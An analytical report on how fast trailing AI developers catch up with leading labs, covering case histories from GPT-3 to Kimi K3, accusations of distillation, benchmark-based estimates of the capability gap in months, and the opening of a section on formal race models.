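Followers were reproducing leading results long before they had deep-research tools or AI agents. The four cases in this table are recent and fairly well documented. In each, the follower could have learned from published papers, researchers it hired, or the outputs or released weights of other models, or it could have worked out the method for itself.

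| Original | What the leader disclosed | First comparable result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | A detailed paper, but no weights | Gopher (DeepMind, December 2020); first open equivalent, OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) | 7 months; 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, November 2020) | An outline of the design | RoseTTAFold (University of Washington, July 2021), somewhat less accurate | About 7 months |
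| o1 (OpenAI, September 2024) | The general approach | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 months |
| No single result; the best closed models of 2026 | Access to the models, but few methods | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026), still behind | Perhaps 4 to 6 months |

### GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and could often do a new task when given a few examples. The paper described the model's design, size and mixture of training text. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model.

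Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, 2022) examines how nine models similar to GPT-3 were developed. It reports that DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, by December 2020 but did not describe it publicly for another year. Outside researchers waited 23 months after GPT-3 for an equally good model whose weights they could obtain. That model was OPT-175B, which Meta built as a deliberate copy of GPT-3.

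*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) found that until then, developers mostly made small changes to known methods, trained their own models and kept them private. Their main obstacle was a lack of compute, followed by a lack of machine-learning and engineering expertise. Lack of information was a smaller obstacle because the GPT-3 paper was public from the start.

*The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022) also estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and about $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed attempts, the estimated totals are about $49 million and $6 million, though the first could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. On the central estimates, OpenAI spent about $37 million on trial and error and Meta spent about $4 million. Cottier attributes the fall in costs to cheaper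 chips, published information and open-source software.

The paper probably saved Meta a lot of money, but it did not make Meta quick. Meta's core team of 11 needed 78 days for the project, about a ninth of the 23 months.

Several of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They could build on GPT-3 without relying on the paper because they knew from experience much of what a paper leaves out.

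### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In November 2020 it won by a wide margin at CASP14, a competition to predict protein shapes that were not yet public. At the time, DeepMind described only the outline of its method.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho writes that outsiders knew the system went straight from the sequences of related proteins to a finished structure. They also knew that it used attention, which lets a model weigh how much each part of its input matters to the others, and that one component could handle a protein in any orientation. They did not know the exact architecture, the training objective or the techniques that made training work.

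David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used these hints to build RoseTTAFold, which it published on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on the competition's proteins and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent. By Ho's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold may have used only half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

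Ho compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved after one had shown it was possible. A laboratory that knows a problem can be solved will put more effort into solving it. In this case, the laboratory still had to work out most of the solution independently, because DeepMind's detailed paper came too late for it to use.

The case offers only limited encouragement to developers of language models. AlphaFold 2 needed less than a thousandth of the compute that DeepSeek later used for R1, so a university laboratory could afford to try reproducing it. The laboratory had also worked on protein structure for decades, so it had the expertise to do a lot with an outline of the method.

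### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, and it published graphs showing that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the rewards. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

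DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1, and released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, about the same as o1. On the day R1 came out, Moonshot published a reasoning model trained in a similar way, which suggests that other strong developers could find the method once they knew it was worth looking for.

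DeepSeek explained its method in the R1 paper. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without giving it any worked examples of reasoning to imitate. The model answered each question several times, and a simple program marked the answers, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, then compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the others in its group:

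advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes answers like the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the question has no effect on training. Training this way raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

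DeepSeek published GRPO, one of the main ingredients for reproducing o1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. The announcement gave DeepSeek a good reason to use much more compute on GRPO.

The four months may not be a good measure of OpenAI's lead. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lag longer. But Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is right, a company with strong researchers and a strong starting model needed little more than the hint in the announcement to reproduce the approach.

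R1 made the same step much easier for everyone else. DeepSeek released the weights as well as the paper. It also used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models to reason like R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME, though one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Baidu later dropped its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as one reason. By February 2025, anyone who wanted a reasoning model could read a method, download a finished model or train on its full reasoning, none of which OpenAI had offered with o1.

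### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, approached the general level of the best closed models rather than copying any single result. Moonshot conceded that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The essay *On Kimi K3* put it at least four months behind the frontier and most likely about six.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes several of the methods behind the model, including Kimi Delta Attention. Ordinary attention stores an entry for every earlier token, so memory use grows with the length of the text. Kimi Delta Attention uses a fixed-size store instead. For each new token, the model looks up what is stored under that token's key, compares it with the new value, and adds the difference. Older material fades at different rates in different parts of the store.

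Moonshot first published Kimi Delta Attention in October 2025. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes a typical case of borrowing it. That developer's engineers took models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and replaced Gated DeltaNet, a similar mechanism that Alibaba had used, with Kimi Delta Attention. Mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points, so they adopted it. Although the method was already public, the engineers had to train several models before they could decide whether to use it.

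Moonshot also borrows from others. K3 uses versions of DeepSeek's memory-saving attention design and of Muon, the optimiser that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. It has 896 experts, or specialised sub-networks, but uses only 16 for each token. Moonshot estimates that all its changes, including better data and training recipes, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that Moonshot's 47-page technical report covers the model's architecture, data and training.

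It is much less clear how far K3 depends on other companies' models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

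The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's uneven abilities, with weaknesses in cybersecurity and mathematics, could be a sign of distillation. A developer that distils a model copies mainly the skills covered by its queries. But Moonshot could equally have neglected those two subjects while training K3 entirely on its own data.

### Ho's argument about the compute gap

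Ho asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them at all. A tenth is a realistic figure for some Chinese companies, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

A trailing developer can invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Ho judges each route by whether it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one, since a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

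Ho thinks invention probably favours the leaders. Scarcity does push developers towards efficient designs such as GRPO, and a risky idea that fails wastes less compute when the training run is small. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so the leaders can test more ideas, and some of the best methods help mainly at large scale. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn around $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for purchasing power. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google, not their poorer rivals, developed modern language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute) and reasoning models.

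Replication helps followers catch up, but it still takes time and compute. A follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might need three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The follower must also find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment.

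Leaders also read the academic literature, and they can copy followers, especially those that release their models. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that other American firms already build on Chinese work. Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2, and the start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. China's commerce ministry claims that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

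Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, but many others leave universities for the leading companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Ho guesses that higher pay is part of the reason. A new employee can explain failed experiments and unwritten settings that no reading tool could find, so hiring is probably the quickest legal way to learn about them.

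Meta is the best test of how much hiring alone can help a follower catch up. It hired many researchers in 2025 and has far more compute than the Chinese companies, yet it was still behind the three leaders in late 2026. It might have been further behind without those researchers.

Ho considers distillation the most promising route. When DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's models on R1's reasoning, the gain on science questions was equivalent to several times more pre-training compute (pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text). On mathematics questions, the saving was more than a hundredfold. Ho distrusts figures that vary so much between two tests, so he also looks at broader evidence:

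- Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used other techniques as well as distillation, so this is an upper limit.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they learned from. Yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time.

He tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but he doubts that the reduction is tenfold. A much smaller student model cannot hold all of its teacher's knowledge, and distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Leaders can also keep their best models private. A follower that wants a model to reason well in many settings will probably still have to build the reinforcement learning tasks and pay for the training.

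Suppose distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of four. On the earlier illustrative index, where each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points, a tenfold gap in compute puts the follower 10 points behind. Distillation would recover about 6 of these. To recover the other 4, the follower would need methods 2.5 times as efficient as the leader's.

Moonshot announced K3 three months after Ho's essay, with an efficiency gain of exactly that size. But the gain is relative to K2, Moonshot's earlier model. The leaders have also improved their methods over the same period, so Moonshot may have closed little or none of the gap.

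K3's results fit Ho's view fairly well. *On Kimi K3* notes that the model's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. It argues that K3's practical performance was not clearly better than expected for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It also judges that the lag had shrunk when measured in months, though each month now brings more progress. Moonshot therefore kept pace, and perhaps gained a little, largely by building a much bigger model.

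Moonshot's efficiency is hard to judge because outsiders don't know how much compute it had. A White House official said that it had used banned Nvidia chips for K3, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. Moonshot had much less money than the leading labs. It raised $2 billion in May 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, so Moonshot's funding round would have covered less than three weeks of it.

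### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges each company had with Claude. Ho assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which allows a rough estimate of how much training text each company obtained.

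| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Coding, tool use, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. By that standard, Moonshot and MiniMax took enough to make a real difference to the later stages of training. DeepSeek took less, but what it took could still be valuable because it used Claude to grade answers. A good grader can replace the simple marking program in reinforcement learning when a question has no single right answer. None of the three took enough to replace pre-training, however. MiniMax's 130 billion tokens are less than 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek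 trained V3.

Distillation can also be very fast. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An embargo on papers does not slow distillation, but a leader could slow it by releasing the model later or to fewer customers.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies and supports the export controls that hold them back. OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

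On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made broader accusations in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3.

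The agencies also accused DeepSeek of using American models for R1. The models they listed include Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, so at least part of the accusation must concern models later than the original R1. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure excluded the cost of data from distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

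AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that distillation has spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. Reuters examined over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described an early experiment. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

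A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The insiders' view seems more plausible. The documents and account data make it very likely that Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale, but counts of exchanges measure the companies' effort, not the benefit. Some of the companies' own methods clearly work, since other developers have tested Kimi Delta Attention and gained from it. A company could measure the effect of distillation by training a model with and without the American outputs, but none of the accused companies has published such a comparison.

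### What faster reading could have saved

Faster reading could have cut at most a few weeks from the 23 months between the release of the GPT-3 paper and Meta's reproduction of the model. Any competent team could have studied the paper in days. Meta could have saved far more time by starting earlier.

In the AlphaFold 2 case, a research-synthesis tool might have helped the laboratory find earlier work on the components DeepMind had mentioned, but it could not have found details DeepMind had not yet published. It would again have saved a few weeks at most, out of seven months.

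DeepSeek was in a similar position after o1. Even if its researchers had spent one of the four months before R1 reading about reinforcement learning, a tool that let them read four times as fast would have saved about three weeks. They probably spent much less time reading, since they had published one of the main methods themselves. Reading mattered more for developers who followed R1, because they could learn the method from DeepSeek's paper.

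Moonshot has not said how long its researchers spent reading before they built K3. If they spent a month, the same tool would have saved three weeks there too. Faster reading would not have sped up distillation, hiring or the training run in any of the four cases.

No account of the four cases credits a research-synthesis tool with any of the progress. This is to be expected for the first two, because the followers finished before such tools were very useful. Google launched its deep-research agent only six weeks before DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot had access to much better tools but does not mention using one to develop K3. The lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the tools made no difference, since engineers rarely record how they found a paper.

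Moonshot and MiniMax credit AI with helping them build and train models rather than read papers. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising GPU kernels late in the model's development. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

K3 may also make it harder to separate reading papers from rebuilding their results. In a demonstration, Moonshot AI had it reproduce a known result in astrophysics. The model compared more than 20 papers, found inconsistencies in their formulas and wrote over 3,000 lines of code. This took about two hours, and Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would have needed one to two weeks. If K3 can do the same with machine-learning papers, other trailing developers, who can download its weights, will be able to save time on both reading and rebuilding.

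## Measured capability gaps between leaders and followers

Case histories cover only a few models, but several organisations test all the main ones and estimate how far the best open-weight or Chinese models trail the leaders. Most of their estimates since late 2025 fall between three and nine months. We can also use these estimates to check roughly whether research-synthesis tools drove catch-up. If they did, the gap should have shrunk after the tools spread in 2025.

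### How to compute a gap in months

Analysts usually measure the gap by how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass K2.6's score, with 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind when it came out.

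An analyst could also measure the gap from the release of GPT-5, which K2.6 only just beats, and get more than eight months. Because companies release models at intervals, an analyst can't tell from the scores when between August and November the leaders' unreleased models passed 151.6.

The gap also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. A follower that is four months behind on each release day and releases a model every three months is five and a half months behind on average. Estimates made just after a follower's release therefore understate its average lag.

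The scores also have margins of error, which Epoch AI estimates by recalculating its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treats an open-weight model as matching an older leading model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. By this rule, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. If the open-weight model must have the higher score on the index itself, the average is six months.

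All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A leader deciding how long it can spend on safety needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two gaps are equal if the follower repeats the leader's progress after a constant delay, but they differ if either developer changes speed. The second gap is also a forecast, so it is much less certain.

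### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap between closed and open-weight models by comparing the dates on which they had reached each score on its index since January 2023. For 2026 it switched to the day-by-day method described above. It also compares Chinese with American models day by day, treating scores within one point as equal.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. It combined the results with a method from educational testing, in which a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

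p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI scales capability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied a similar method to a newer Chinese model.

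Two other estimates cover only cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index.

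The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that no single set of benchmarks suits every period. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They chose benchmarks for each era and measured how long open models took to match that era's first leading model.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap (months) |
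|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models since 2023 | 3.5 on average |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
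| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to match the first leading models of the agent era | 4.8 to 6 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber tests | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag rose from 3.5 to 4 months, but the change is too small to mean much. The earlier estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the method changed between estimates. The gap in points suggests the stricter estimate of six months is closer to the truth for early 2026. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, and leading models gain about 14 points a year, so a gain of 8 points takes them nearly seven months.

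Chinese models have a longer average lag than open-weight models partly because the Chinese figure excludes Meta, whose open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024. The longest Chinese lag, 14 months, comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are now open-weight, so the two comparisons have become almost the same.

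Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, then 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to match it, a drop of less than a third from 8.5 months. With only three eras to compare, the halving depends on which model the analyst measures from.

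Their figure of 8.5 months is also about twice the four months between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in the case histories. R1 matched o1 on a mathematics competition but scored 12 points lower on SemiAnalysis's broader set of tests, and DeepSeek needed an updated version to close that gap.

AISI found that the gap had narrowed more clearly on cyber tasks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the simulated networks. Both older models predate Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Open-weight models may take longer to match those jumps.

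### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and beat both Fable 5 and Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead was gone. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued that China had caught up.

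The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot's benchmarks included 12 for vision and 12 for agents, but little serious mathematics and nothing on cybersecurity or long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The same analysis shows that the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of index. On the Intelligence Index, K3 was about 1.5 months behind the leaders. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths. On Epoch's index, which accounts for benchmark difficulty, K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5 and was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Comparing the fitted trend lines for the two countries gave a gap of 6.1 months.

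Government tests found a much larger gap in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, models tried to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The strongest models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

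K3 had therefore caught up in some kinds of coding and agent work, but its overall lag was more plausibly four to six months. Some parts of the model may have been further behind. *On Kimi K3* cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind and the later stages of training were less far behind.

The forward gap was longer. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would score 161 on Epoch's index. On their overall trend, Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. On its steeper trend, Moonshot would reach it in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. Mythos Preview was a large jump for Anthropic, and K3 was still 5.5 points below its estimated score.

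### The gap in late 2026

The American companies released several stronger models that autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 166 points on Epoch's index, and two other American models had scored higher. K3's preliminary score would put it more than 10 points behind. On 1 September, the best open model had trailed by only 5 points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

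Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it still trailed the leader on the Intelligence Index by 12 points in October and 19 in November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), however, put K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

As in the earlier economic model, the gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's score exactly six months later. If the leader speeds up from 14 points a year to 25, roughly Anthropic's recent rate by scaling01's estimate, the gap grows from 7 points to 12.5 over the next six months.

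| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 153 | 7 |
| 3 | 166.25 | 156.5 | 9.75 |
| 6 | 172.5 | 160 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 185 | 172.5 | 12.5 |

The follower stays six months behind the leader throughout. For the first six months, it repeats the leader's earlier, slower progress, so the gap grows by nearly a point a month. The gap then stays at 12.5 points.

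Percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. The 8-point gap on Epoch's index in early 2026 was about 5 percent of the leaders' scores, but it equaled the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Forecasts for the coming months are less favourable to the Chinese companies. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that their models could fall up to nine months behind, and cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

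### Why the estimates disagree

A developer chooses which results to publish, and it can train its models on tasks like those in public benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, but CAISI estimated eight months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

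The private tests showed a larger gap partly because their questions were secret and partly because they were hard. On three public mathematics tests, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent or more, which left little room for a gap to show. On a difficult public set of cybersecurity challenges, V4 Pro scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. Public tests may therefore understate the gap as much because they are too easy as because their questions are familiar to the models.

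Several people who have used the models also suspect tuning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought K3 was brittle in a way that suggested Moonshot had tuned it to benchmarks and somewhat weakened its general ability (Clark, in *Import AI 465*). Clark's company competes with Moonshot, but Cloutier and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own results. Although K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

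The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between the US and China widening up to V4 Pro, while the Intelligence Index shows it holding fairly steady. But CAISI later found GLM-5.2 only about six months behind, so it does not always report a widening gap.

Estimates of the gap differ partly because the gap varies by skill. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, while K3 was at the front in web design. A single figure averages over these differences, and each index weights the skills differently.

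For anyone interested in safety margins, unreleased models are probably the largest source of error in measured gaps. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but Anthropic did not release Fable 5, a model of similar ability, until 9 June. If K3 had matched Fable 5 on the day Moonshot announced K3, it would have been 37 days behind Fable 5's release and 142 days behind Anthropic's internal access to Mythos Preview. Cloutier and colleagues note that such delays are not new, since OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it.

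### The record before and after deep-research tools

Google and OpenAI had both launched deep-research agents by February 2025. A developer needs months to turn what it reads into a finished model, so any effect of the tools should appear in models from about the second half of 2025 onwards.

The record since then is mixed. The lag shrank in AISI's cyber tests and in SemiAnalysis's comparison of eras. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models stayed about the same, and CAISI's chart showed Chinese models falling further behind until May 2026.

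*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) used data from one company to measure the lag of open models in two ways. On the Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Extending that trend gave the date in the title, though Raschka found a lag of three months on that date. But the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks stayed flat throughout, at just under five months.

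Where the gap shrank, it often began shrinking too early for the tools to be the cause, so something else was already helping open models catch up. The decline Dborin found started about six months before Google's launch. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also describes a gap that had been narrowing for two years, to between four and eight months.

The timing of one change fits research-synthesis tools better as an explanation. scaling01 found that Chinese companies had been improving faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since some time between August and October 2025. By then, deep-research agents were widely available, and Alibaba had released one that anyone could download. But scaling01 was looking for the start of large-scale distillation and considered the date weak evidence even for that. The date can't show whether distillation or research tools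 caused the change. Epoch's index, by contrast, shows no sign that Chinese companies as a group are on course to overtake American ones.

Either distillation or larger training runs could have produced all of the observed narrowing. K3 has almost twice as many parameters as V4 Pro, and a bigger model usually scores higher whether or not research-synthesis tools helped its developers. No developer has published enough about its work to separate these effects. Nearly all developers also gained access to the tools at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them.

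Release timing also adds noise to the measured gap. If Anthropic and OpenAI had released Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 38 days later, K3 would have ranked first on the Intelligence Index on the day it was announced. Its measured gap would have been zero instead of about six weeks, with no difference in Moonshot's model or methods.

A flat gap doesn't show that the tools are useless to followers, either. The leaders had more compute and were using AI agents heavily in their own research, which should have widened the gap. Followers might have fallen further behind without the tools.

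The expected effect is also very small compared with the uncertainty. In the earlier illustrative model, faster reading cut the lag by about three weeks, while the confidence interval on Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is more than four months wide. An effect that halved every follower's lag should have been visible in most of these series unless something offset it, but a saving of three weeks would not show up in any of them.

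## Formal models of races and the size of the lead

Even a saving of three weeks could matter if a leader needs those weeks to make its AI model safe. Several researchers have built simple mathematical models of races to develop a powerful and dangerous technology, in which each competitor can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the best-known model, a smaller lead always means more danger. In later models, whether a smaller lead means more danger depends on how much luck the race involves and on whether a losing follower gives up or gambles.

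### The basic race

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in AI & Society in 2016). In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and m, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

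A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

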